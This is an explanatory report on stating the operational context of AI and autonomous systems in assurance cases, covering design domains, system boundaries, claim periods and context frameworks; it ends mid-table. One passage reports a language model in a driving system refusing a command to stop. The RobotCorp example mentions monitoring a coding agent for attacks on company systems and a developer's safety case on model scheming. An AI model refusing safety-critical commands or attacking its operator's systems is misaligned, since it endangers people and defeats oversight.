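# Defining the Operational Context of AI Systems for Assurance Cases

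## What an assurance case is and why it needs a stated context

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN body adopted in June 2026, require them from manufacturers.

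A system's operational context is everything about its use and surroundings that the assurance case relies on: the task, place, conditions, people, connected systems, human oversight and time period. Readers most easily skip the part of the case that states this context, but an argument that holds in one setting may fail in another even if the system's code has not changed.

### Claim, argument and evidence

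The reference text for drawing such arguments is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a graphical notation with separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. An argument is a connected series of claims in which the lower ones support the one at the top. The lowest claims rest on evidence, such as test results, analyses or proofs.

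The standard includes a small example, an argument that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The argument rests on two claims. The first is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard (a condition that can lead to harm) they identified, and the second is that they built the software with a degree of rigour that fits those hazards. The first claim is supported by a separate claim for each hazard. The claim that hazard H1 no longer exists is supported by formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. The claims that hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year and hazard H3 below one in a thousand are supported by a fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of component failures that could produce a hazard.

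Drawing an argument as a diagram does not guarantee that it is sound, as SCSC itself warns, but it helps a critic see what to challenge. A critic can ask whether the fault tree is correct, or whether there were only three hazards, since the example explicitly assumes that the developers found them all. A box beside the top claim is labelled "Operating Role and Context". Without the document that box refers to, the probabilities have no clear meaning. For example, a figure of one in a million per year for a plant that starts up twice a year is of little use to an engineer assessing a plant that starts up every morning.

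### From fixed sites to moving vehicles

Safety cases developed in Britain around fixed sites. *Regulatory reform*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, traces the idea to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), names the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough as the main influence for other industries on land.

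On 6 July 1988, the disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that regulation should require an operator to submit a safety case for "each of its installations". The regulations followed in 1992, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Under the inquiry's wording, an operator with five platforms had to submit five safety cases, and the site determined much of the context for each one.

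A driverless car has no fixed site, but the UN rules of June 2026 still adopt the safety-case approach, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as their foundation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer has to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, adds that the drafters did not prescribe a single performance threshold. Much therefore depends on which roads, speeds and weather the manufacturer's argument covers, and the manufacturer has to write those down.

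### The same system in two settings

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water. The same spill by the same robot does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of a person who needs assistance, because the harm depends on who has to walk across the floor.

A change of setting can also make a system work worse. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* (Osborne and Hawkins) describes tests on sensors for a robot that carries small packages around an office. The testers used three awkward objects (a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container) and varied the level, angle and temperature of the light. No single sensor detected all three objects under all the lighting conditions. A robot that relied on one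 of those sensors might be safe in a corridor when it is lit but dangerous there at night. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, can miss a translucent wall or door.

"This robot is safe" and "this model is safe" are therefore incomplete claims, because neither specifies a context. SCSC writes that "Claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context." Specifying one is hardest for a general-purpose language model, whose developer may release it without fixing a task or a setting.

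### The operational design domain

Engineers in automated driving call the setting the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Its 2014 first edition relied more on the term "driving mode", a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The 2016 revision made ODD the preferred term for many of those uses and defined it as the specific conditions for which engineers design a system or feature, including driving modes. The limits may concern geography, road type, environment, traffic, speed or time. One of the examples is a system for use only on a particular military base, below 25 mph and in daylight.

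SAE International then pairs the level with the domain and calls the pair a usage specification, such as "level 4 in designated urban centres". The level specifies only how person and machine divide the work, not where the machine can do its share. *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, also lists the ODD among fifteen points for manufacturers to document and defines it as how and where the vehicle "is supposed to function and operate".

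Researchers have used the term for quite different things. Osborne and Hawkins collect six definitions, two of them nearly alike. Applying each definition to the same case can show how much they differ. Suppose snow falls on the route of a vehicle whose designers never considered snow.

| An ODD is... | Is the snow inside the ODD? |
|---|---|
| the conditions for which engineers design the system (two versions) | No |
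| everything the system can meet on the road | Yes |
| some subset of the situations a human driver could deal with | Unclear until someone says which subset |
| an abstraction of the operational context | Only if the abstraction includes weather |
| the domain over which the vehicle can operate safely | Only if the vehicle turns out to cope |

The definition of the operational design domain (ODD) determines what a manufacturer commits to in a safety case. If the ODD is the set of conditions that engineers designed for, the manufacturer can openly exclude snow, but somebody still has to keep the vehicle out of it. If the ODD is everything the vehicle can meet on the road, a case that omits snow is incomplete, and the manufacturer would have to list more conditions than anyone can.

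The definition by safe operation is worse, because it makes "the vehicle is safe within its ODD" true by definition. Any crash the vehicle caused would show that it had left the ODD. An assurance case based on this definition could never be wrong, so a regulator would have nothing to check. The definition by design intent seems the most usable of the six for an assurance case, because someone can write down the boundary before the first trip and compare the trip with it afterwards. Under this definition, the safety claim still has to be argued from evidence.

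Standards bodies have mostly continued to define the operational design domain by design intent. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its wording from the 2018 edition of the SAE document. The confusion that Osborne and Hawkins report comes largely from research papers, though they also cite Siddartha Khastgir's complaint that people interpret the term to fit their products or preconceptions.

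### York's alternative

Osborne and Hawkins agree with Khastgir's definition of an ODD as the environment that a system is both designed for and able to operate in safely. But they dropped the term because it has competing meanings, and proposed the operational domain model (ODM) for all autonomous systems. An ODM represents the things a system must interact with safely while it does its tasks, and is intended to inform safety analysis.

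The new name also reflects a disagreement about whether the description of the context or the safety analysis comes first. Gyllenhammar and colleagues, whose definition appears above, saw the ODD mainly as a way to limit the safety analysis to what is necessary. Osborne and Hawkins argue instead that the analysis must always be complete, and that the model needs only as much detail as the analysis requires. Their position is stronger, because if the description limits the analysis, nobody looks for hazards in whatever the description leaves out, and so nobody finds the omission.

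They also keep the model narrow. Krzysztof Czarnecki had suggested that an ODD may restrict the vehicle's behaviour and state as well as its environment, but they leave such restrictions to safety requirements. Two companion descriptions cover what the system can do on its own and its operating scenarios, the sequences of actions and events it may go through. Their example is a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. To judge what happens when the front LiDAR fails, an analyst has to know what the shuttle is doing, what is around it (other vehicles, people, weather) and which scenario is under way, such as a pedestrian crossing.

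The new term has not ended the ambiguity. Hawkins and colleagues, including Osborne, say in their guidance that the car industry often calls the ODM the ODD. They define the ODM as the scope within which developers can demonstrate acceptable safety, which comes close to the circular definition. They avoid circularity by having the developer write the model down, gather evidence that its scope and detail are right, and argue separately that the system has dealt with the hazards inside it.

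### Three things called context

The word "context" can be confusing because engineers use it for the world a system works in, a description of that world, and a symbol in an argument diagram. In the control system example, the world is the plant, including its operators and dust. The description is the document on the system's operating role and context. The symbol is a box, labelled C1, that links the document to the top claim.

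A context box need not describe the operating context. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* (Graydon, 2014) makes this point and reproduces the control system diagram, in which only one of the five context boxes, C1, refers to the operating context. The others refer to the system definition, the tolerable risk targets, the hazard list and some guidance on software rigour. A search for "context" in a safety case will therefore find all of these.

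Readers can also disagree about what a box commits its author to. Graydon takes C2, which attaches the system's definition to the top claim, and finds three possible readings:

- The author asserts that the system in operation matches the definition, and someone has to check that.
- The author is only identifying which system the argument is about, which cannot be true or false.
- The author is pointing to a document where the reader can look up details, with no determinate effect on the argument.

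Graydon rejects reading a context box as an assertion, because GSN guidance bars context boxes from carrying information that supports a claim. A hospital or fleet operator may still take a box labelled "operating context" as the author's assurance that the description matches the real setting, when the author has only said which description to read.

The box can therefore cite the wrong document or version, or the document can fail to match the world. An insulin pump argument that Graydon reproduces includes both as sources of doubt. The first is whether the argument cites the correct version of the pump's design document. The second is whether patients might alter the pump in use, so that it no longer matches the document. The reply given is that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's internal checks would very probably reveal it. This document describes a device, but a description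 of a setting can go wrong in the same two ways.

### Why autonomy raises the stakes

For most of the history of safety cases, a human could make up for gaps in the description of a system's operating context. Osborne and Hawkins observe that people trust a human to oversee a traditional system and react safely to the unexpected. A bus driver slows down at a flooded street even if no document mentions floods. A driverless shuttle may have nobody to do this, so its developers have to understand the hazardous scenarios before it starts work. Osborne and Hawkins concede that completely describing an open environment could be intractable.

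Hawkins and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of the scenarios a system may have to deal with. Narrowing the ODM reduces the number of scenarios, but some of those that remain are still unknown to the developers. An unknown scenario may be hazardous, and nobody will have analysed it or built in a protection against it. An urban street has too many possible scenarios for anyone to specify them all. Hawkins and colleagues advise making the unknown part as small as possible and designing systems that can adapt safely to what nobody planned for. They also split the top of the safety argument into two claims, one about operation inside the defined context and one about operation outside it.

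Many autonomous systems keep a person in reserve. At SAE International's level 3, the car drives itself, but a user must be ready to take over on request and has at least several seconds to do so. That user is a weak safeguard against a poor description of the operational context. The 2016 text assigns roles according to the system's design, not how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver. The level 3 user is also not expected to notice a fault that is not apparent, such as the glass falling out of a side mirror. A developer who relies on a person to catch what the description missed needs evidence of what such people notice, and should include their attention, training and workload in the description.

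## Stating the purpose, the system boundary and the period covered

The author of an assurance case has to state which decision the case supports, what the system is for, which parts the case covers, and how long the claim lasts before listing road types, users or kinds of input. An analyst cannot identify what surrounds a system, or what might go wrong with it, until someone has defined its boundary.

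### The decision and the purpose

An assurance case supports a decision, and that decision determines how much the case has to show. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share a workspace with people, for instance in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent (a program that writes and submits code) built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model.

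The original decision was whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use across the company. Barrett and colleagues found no workable case for that, so they narrowed the use to a coding agent for the product development team. They later changed the decision so that the head of product development would decide only whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence, and would leave deployment to a later review. A manager who came across the resulting safety case without knowing this could easily take it as permission to deploy the agent, although much of its evidence is marked "To be gathered".

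The purpose needs the same care. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for the US Department of Defense in which developers describe the need before the system, covering the operating environment, the current state, what is lacking and the desired end state. A written purpose helps people recognise when the system is being used for something else. If RobotCorp's finance department used the coding agent to reconcile invoices, the safety case would not cover that use, and the change of purpose might also create new legal duties.

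### A claim limited to a defined scope

Kapusta and colleagues include the limit on scope in their top-level claim. For every system, the claim is that as long as it stays within its "defined scope", it will produce the results it is meant to produce and create no unacceptable risk at any stage of its life. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists claims of this kind separately from claims that assert safety directly.

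A limited claim is easier to support, but a great deal then depends on the word "scope", which is not among the framework's thirteen definitions. Its content has to come from the preparatory steps, in which developers document:

- the mission and how the organisation will employ the system
- the expected use and the scope of operations, including foreseeable misuse
- the requirements, architecture and stakeholders
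- the AI components, with their algorithms, models and data
- the interactions between the AI, people and other systems, and who is accountable

The scope should include foreseeable misuse, such as a tired analyst pasting an AI summary into a targeting report without checking it. Developers may be tempted to leave such misuse out because nobody intends it. But if the scope excluded every unintended use, the claim would be circular, as it would be if the operational design domain were defined as the conditions in which the system operates safely.

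The framework leaves developers and their organisation to set the levels of performance and acceptable risk, so two teams could follow every step and still produce scopes of very different precision.

### Inside, outside and left out

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining system scope*, a page of guidance from the University of York, gives the reason for drawing a boundary with care: the assurance process will not consider anything outside it, and responsibility for the rest lies elsewhere. Under "Practical guidance" the page has only the words "To be determined". The RobotCorp description is useful here because it sorts the parts of one system in some detail. (The "scaffold" in the table is the software around a model that gives it instructions and lets it use tools.)

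| Position | What RobotCorp puts there |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary, so RobotCorp assures it | Gemini 2.5 with RobotCorp's scaffold and permissions; controls that monitor the generated code; changes to the robots that limit the harm if bad code gets through; monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems |
| Environment, on which RobotCorp relies without assuring it | the Gemini 2.5 agent as Google supplies it; the internet and wider network; corporate functions; laws and regulators; the decision-maker |
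| Inside the claim, but argued in separate cases | harm from human malice; harm from the agent's ordinary mistakes |
| Out of scope | full assurance of the company's cybersecurity |

Gemini 2.5 appears twice because RobotCorp is responsible for how the model behaves with the company's tools and permissions, but not for the model that Google supplies to everyone.

It is less obvious why a case about a coding agent should include the robots. Barrett and colleagues report that the case became feasible only when they widened the system to include the development process and the robots' surroundings, because that gave them places to add controls. For example, a hard physical limit on a robot's output works even if the code is faulty.

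RobotCorp's top-level claim covers both malice and mistakes, but the entries on them leave the argument to two other cases. The claim has no support until somebody writes those cases. Barrett and colleagues wrote neither, which is reasonable in an exercise, but they add that a real team that left misuse to another case might have chosen the wrong risks to focus on.

The treatment of cybersecurity is more awkward, because RobotCorp would watch for attacks by the agent partly through general IT security controls that it has declined to assure in full. An author can show such gaps by noting beside each exclusion which other document covers the matter and who owns that document, or that nobody covers it.

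### The model alone or the whole system

With an AI system, the author also has to decide whether the assured object is the model alone or the model with its prompts, tools, memory, filters and human overseers. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech, has a language model interpret it, and turns the answer into a command that moves the vehicle. They tested four models on the same thirty spoken commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking.

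In sandbox tests by Feakins and colleagues, one model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers arrived in under a tenth of a second, while some models that do better on other tasks took many seconds. A refusal or a short wait is a nuisance in a chat window, but either could cause a collision in a moving car. Tests of the model alone would record the refusal and the delay without revealing that danger. Feakins and colleagues offer their results as evidence that such failures exist, not of how often they happen on the road.

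Many of the safeguards on language models are plain-text instructions about how to behave. If a safety claim depends on a sentence in the prompt, the prompt is part of the assured system, and an employee who edits that sentence has changed the system. The same applies to a filter that blocks certain outputs or a permission setting that keeps the agent out of a database.

Human overseers belong inside the boundary for the same reason, whenever the claim depends on them to catch errors. RobotCorp's code controls include engineers who review the agent's changes. The team member who played the decision-maker for this part of the exercise was unsure how those engineers would behave under pressure to do more work.

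An assurance case can rely on a claim about the model alone only if that claim holds regardless of the prompts, tools and people around the model. Few useful safety claims do, so for most deployments it makes sense for the case to cover the configured system and its overseers.

### How long the claim holds

RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The claim covers every configuration used in that period, meaning each combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the agent can still propose code changes, but it cannot merge them into the product until the company has validated the new configuration.

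Neither limit accounts for gradual change. Barrett and colleagues note that the agent can become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers, even though no configuration change triggers a new check. RobotCorp could count the agent's stored memory as part of the configuration, but then almost every working day would produce a new configuration. Clearing the memory at fixed intervals might be more practical, though it would make the agent somewhat less useful.

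The case also contains a much longer period, over which harm is counted. Barrett and colleagues define unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, and they measure it over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. If the agent writes a faulty line in the second month and a robot kills a worker four years later, that death counts. A reader who saw only the words "over the next 3 months" could miss this. An author should state both how long the system may operate under the claim and how long its consequences count.

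Kapusta and colleagues instead make a claim that applies to the system "throughout its lifecycle", which they define as everything from design to disposal. After fielding, however, assurance depends on the system staying within scope, remaining effective and keeping its risks acceptable. The organisation must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when it identifies risks it may not have anticipated.

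The two arrangements differ most when people are too busy to reassess the system. RobotCorp's claim lapses after three months if nobody acts. A lifecycle claim can look valid long after a missed reassessment, unless the organisation also sets a date on which it must stop using the system. For a system built on a model that its supplier updates every few months, an expiry date seems safer.

### The supplier's case and the deployer's case

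RobotCorp did not build Gemini 2.5, and most organisations that deploy AI also use models they did not build. Transport engineers have proposed using two assurance cases when one organisation builds a system and another deploys it. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, covers driverless electric pods and shuttles that travel at up to 20 mph.

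Under HORIBA MIRA's proposal, the manufacturer writes a vehicle safety case. This defines the vehicle's operational design domain and required behaviours, and addresses hazards, including those that arise when the vehicle crosses the edge of the domain. The operator writes a deployment safety case for a "target operating domain", meaning the actual route or area. The operator has to show that the route is compatible with the manufacturer's design domain, test the vehicle under conditions representative of that route, and have suitable procedures for maintenance and incidents. HORIBA MIRA requires a named place because some hazards are specific to particular stretches of road. It says, for example, that tests in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

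Unlike the manufacturer of a shuttle, the maker of a microcontroller or a general-purpose software module may not know what product the part will end up in. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, the supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, builds the part to meet them and writes a safety case on that basis. A safety manual lists the "assumptions of use", the conditions that the part's surroundings must meet.

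The buyer then has to check that the assumed requirements match those of the real product and that the product satisfies the assumptions of use. If either check fails, the buyer must add safety measures or find another part. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption.

ZVEI's analysis of a steering-column lock, elsewhere in the same guideline, shows what such an assumption might look like. The software must engage the lock only when the car is standing still, and it gets the car's speed from another control unit. If the signal wrongly reads zero, the steering could lock while the car is moving. ZVEI therefore requires the software to check the signal, and the signal to be supplied at the standard's highest integrity level. A company that sold this software separately would have to put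 the second requirement in the safety manual, because only the buyer can meet it.

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply the same kind of document with their models: a safety case for the model as a component, the conditions under which that case holds, the known ways the model fails, and test results tied to an identified configuration. They report that frontier developers do not currently provide component cases for customers to use. For instance, Google DeepMind's published case on scheming by its models assumes oversight inside Google that a customer does not receive with the model. Customers can hardly produce component cases themselves because, as Feakins and colleagues observe, they do not control the training and have little access to technical details.

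### What falls between two cases

Splitting assurance between two cases can leave a hazard that neither covers. HORIBA MIRA mentions that a vehicle with a customer assistant on board may need less analysis of how the system itself keeps passengers safe. Suppose a manufacturer relies on this, and a year later the operator removes the assistants to save money. Because the operator has not altered the vehicle, it assumes the approved vehicle case still covers the passengers, while the manufacturer assumes the operator is looking after them. If a passenger then collapses between stops, no assistant is there to help.

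HORIBA MIRA anticipates this kind of failure and warns that an operator's changes may conflict with assumptions the manufacturer never documented. Its remedy is a shared change proposal that each party assesses against its own case. The report allows either the manufacturer or the operator to receive the vehicle's data, provided that everyone knows who must act on it. It does not specify which of the two cases should contain the scenario-based tests, so a regulator who adopted the scheme would have to decide that before either party started work.

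AI supply chains make these gaps harder to see. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes model providers, application developers and users who can each generally see and control only their own components. According to interviews with engineers cited in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), people in such chains may take responsibility only for the parts they control and overlook harm elsewhere. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, or may not know they have created one. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so better paperwork from each supplier would not reveal them. Somebody therefore has to test the assembled system and know that it is their job.

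England's National Health Service already requires two assurance cases by law. The manufacturer of a digital health product writes one that it can reuse everywhere, and each organisation that deploys the product must write its own. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues used freedom of information requests in 2025 to find out how many of these cases existed. Among the deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had both cases and 70.1% had no documented assurance.

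These figures cover digital products in general, not just AI, and a missing document does not prove that a product is unsafe. The figures also do not show how often hospitals assumed that the supplier had done the work. A follow-up by the same researchers, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, identifies four causes: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes and the habit of adding safety work to existing jobs. NHS provider trusts reported an average of 107 deployed products, each of which needs its own deployment case, and had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers to oversee that work.

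## Describing the context with a list of dimensions

Once an author has drawn the system boundary, the quickest way to describe what lies outside it is to use an existing context framework. A context framework is a list of dimensions, such as weather, users or location, with categories under each. The author picks the dimensions relevant to the system, gives a value or range for each, and states which values the assurance case permits and which it excludes. Published frameworks differ considerably because they were made for different purposes.

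### The driving lists

The most detailed lists come from automated driving. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which BSI published as the specification PAS 1883, divides a vehicle's surroundings into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle, including its speed.

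Each group branches several times. Rainfall, for example, has five suggested bands, from light rain (below 2.5 mm per hour) to a cloudburst (above 100 mm per hour). The author must also state the period and area over which the rate applies, because rain at the car can be much heavier than the district average.

The international standard ISO 34503 adopted the three groups. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) is still in its first edition. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) presents the new version of PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the ISO standard, without the content that the standard replaced. According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a page from the consultation on the draft, the guide also extends the list with attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. Anyone citing the list itself should now cite ISO 34503.

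The 2020 text is still worth reading for its worked examples. One of them describes a car for larger roads:

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | motorways, A-roads, B-roads | minor roads |
| Lanes | at least two traffic lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide | bus, cycle, tram and emergency lanes |
| Direction of travel | left-hand traffic | right-hand traffic |
| Surface | asphalt, concrete | cobblestones, gravel, granite setts |
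| Exception | | motorways in rainfall |

Khastgir gives this example both as a checklist and as a series of sentences, but only the sentences include the exception. The checklist has "Yes" beside motorways, so a dispatcher who had only the checklist would send the car onto a wet motorway. Khastgir warns that a table is easy to complete but may fail to capture how one attribute depends on another.

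The sentences have problems too. In another example, from an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, the checklist allows snow and standing water at "small depths only", while the sentences allow both at any depth. The car in the table may take bends with a radius of curvature below "1/500 m", which literally means under two millimetres. The intended limit is presumably a radius of at least 500 metres. ISO now requires an objective measurement for every attribute, which should rule out "small depths". It would also help to ask somebody who did not write the finished list to decide a few cases with it.

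### Conditions that nobody listed

Hail appears in neither column of the table. Whether the car may drive in it depends on the choice between restrictive and permissive definitions that Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) describes. A restrictive definition excludes everything the author has not allowed, while a permissive one allows everything the author has not excluded. If the definition is permissive, the manufacturer that forgot hail has claimed that the car can cope with it.

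The restrictive kind seems the better default for an assurance case, because forgetting a condition then reduces service instead of producing a false claim. It does not make the car safe in hail, so the car or its operator still has to notice the hail and stop.

Even a restrictive list can admit more than its author meant. Under ISO's rules, an author who names a broad attribute also includes all its predefined subattributes. "Rainfall" on its own therefore includes cloudbursts, so the maker of a system that can handle only light rain has to state the 2.5 mm limit. Similarly, when an author names a zone, everything inside it belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) unless the author explicitly excludes it. For example, a boundary drawn around a city centre includes any level crossings, roadworks and crowds outside schools.

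ISO's target operational domain is much the same as HORIBA MIRA's target operating domain. ISO adds a current operational domain, the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. Neither the ODD nor the target domain has to contain the other, but if the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, ISO expects further measures to reduce the risk.

### Aviation's two levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the context by level of the system instead of by kind of condition. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants for an operational domain (OD) for the whole AI-based system and an operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the machine-learning model. The ODD refines the OD to the level of detail developers need to select training data and monitor the model's input data in service.

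Suppose a system uses a camera to find the runway. Its OD might give ranges for visibility, time of day and the slope of the runway. The model receives only pixels, so its ODD also needs ranges for image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA wants developers to trace each ODD parameter to the matching OD parameter where there is one.

The two ranges need not be equal. If the system may operate in visibility down to two kilometres but the model performs well enough only above four, the ODD is narrower than the OD, and something else on the aircraft has to handle visibility between two and four kilometres. In exceptional cases, EASA also allows an ODD range wider than the OD range, because this may improve the model's performance. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, and experts on both the system and the model should review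 the ranges and these dependencies.

ODD therefore means different things in the automotive and aviation industries. A car's ODD covers the whole driving system and is closer to an aircraft's OD than to the aircraft's ODD. Someone moving between the industries could easily mistake a statement about the model for one about the vehicle.

EASA places the OD inside a larger document, the concept of operations. This document also lists the end users and describes the training and skills they should have, how tasks are divided between them and the system, and how the two work together when the system performs badly. EASA's framework describes human oversight more fully than the others discussed here, but the OD's parameters include none of these details.

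The guidance may still change. EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, and proposed specifications from November 2025, which it drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA offers no further guidance on how to define the two domains, and proposes a tabular language for defining them. The wet motorway example suggests that the table should also record dependencies between dimensions.

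### Lists for AI systems in general

A language model has no road surface. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the idea of an ODD to such systems. Heidy Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023 and posted it to a preprint server in June 2026. It argues against trying to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task at once, and offers five categories with which assessors can search for hazards in a particular use:

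- **Application or domain** has seventeen sample fields, from arts and culture to human health, law and defence. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.
- **Users and agents** include end users, the users and owners of the model, the people it makes judgements about, the people whose data it contains, data owners, labellers and humans in the loop. For this last group Khlaaf adopts nine roles from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, among them correcting the system, bearing responsibility, slowing it down ("friction") and simply being there ("warm body").
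- **Vector** means the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads. It may be a sensor or other physical part, the training, test or input data, the model and its source code, the software infrastructure, an interface, or the way people deploy, monitor and maintain the system.
- **Protected characteristics** run to nineteen entries, such as age, race, sex, disability, health status, language and migration status.
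- **Assets** are what an organisation may lose or have to protect: compute, data, tools, system components, staff, money and physical property.

Khlaaf calls this a baseline and encourages organisations to add categories of their own.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) uses the ODD for a different purpose. It recommends that developers define the context before they design an auditable and accountable system, especially for uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. It suggests eight factors: the physical and digital environment, geographical location, data sources, interaction with users, tasks, data management, technological constraints and regulatory compliance. Each factor has about a line of explanation and no subcategories. The list could guide a first discussion, but it is not detailed enough to decide whether a given deployment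 falls inside the context.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a classification of AI systems in 2022 to help policymakers compare them. Its five dimensions are people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. They cover matters that the other lists mostly omit, such as how widely people use a system and how autonomously it acts. But classifying a system doesn't specify the conditions it can work in. Two diagnostic tools could receive the same classification even if one worked only with a particular scanner.

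| Framework | Dimensions | Made for | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | scenery; environmental conditions; dynamic elements | specifying where an automated vehicle can drive, and deriving tests | the driver's or dispatcher's role; fleet size; how often each condition occurs |
| EASA | operating parameters with ranges, for the system (OD) and for the model (ODD) | approving machine learning in aviation | a ready-made list of parameters; a format |
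| Khlaaf | application or domain; users and agents; vector; protected characteristics; assets | finding hazards in a particular use of AI | permitted ranges; weather and place; permissions; scale |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | environment; location; data sources; user interaction; tasks; data management; technological constraints; regulation | designing accountable AI systems | categories and ranges; the overseer's role; scale |
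| OECD | people and planet; economic context; data and input; AI model; task and output | comparing systems for policy | limits on use; conditions at a particular site |

### Oversight, permissions, scale and change

ISO deliberately leaves the role of the driver or dispatcher out of the ODD, though it wants the ODD to be understandable to them. This works for a car if other documents describe what the person must do. For a model whose answers a doctor checks, a description without the doctor would omit the main safeguard. Khlaaf has the richest vocabulary for describing people's roles, but "human in the loop, corrective" does not specify whether that person has ten seconds or ten minutes for each case.

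Permissions are harder to find in the lists. Suppose two agents (programs that act through software tools) handle invoices for the same company. One can only draft a payment, while the other can send it. Their entries in Khlaaf's five categories could be identical, although a wrong answer from the second loses money before anyone sees it. Khlaaf was writing in early 2023, with models such as GPT-3 and Bard in mind, and the interface category was probably detailed enough for them. For an agent, the context description should also list what it may read, change, send and spend.

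At a given failure rate, the number of errors depends on how often a system is used. If a system makes one serious error in a million uses, a clinic that uses it a hundred times a day can expect one such error in about 27 years, while a service with ten million uses a day can expect ten every day. ISO's list has entries for the density and flow of traffic around the vehicle, but none for how many vehicles of the same kind are on the road. It also treats all attributes as equally important, so an author who follows it doesn't have to state whether the car meets a tram every minute or once a year.

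Some of the lists deal with change over time, but in a limited way. ISO lets a manufacturer accept heavy rain for up to two minutes, and it allows for roads whose direction of traffic changes with the time of day. Both changes are foreseeable. EASA warns that the environment may drift away from the model's training data and asks for methods to detect this, but its guidance applies only to models that stay frozen after approval. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues include whether a model adapts to new data, but they set no limit on how far it may adapt.

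An author can add all four matters to an existing list. ISO permits extensions if they do not conflict with its own attributes and the author justifies each extension's position in the hierarchy. But Osborne and Hawkins at York doubt that any list of this kind can be complete.

### A skin-cancer classifier in five columns

Khlaaf turns the five categories into columns of a hazard table, with one hazard per row. One row concerns a neural network that classifies possible cancers in pictures of skin. Its training data did not properly represent some groups of people. The hazard occurs when somebody uses the network on skin that is not white, which increases the risk that it classifies a cancer as benign or misses it.

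| Column | Khlaaf's entry | What a clinic would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
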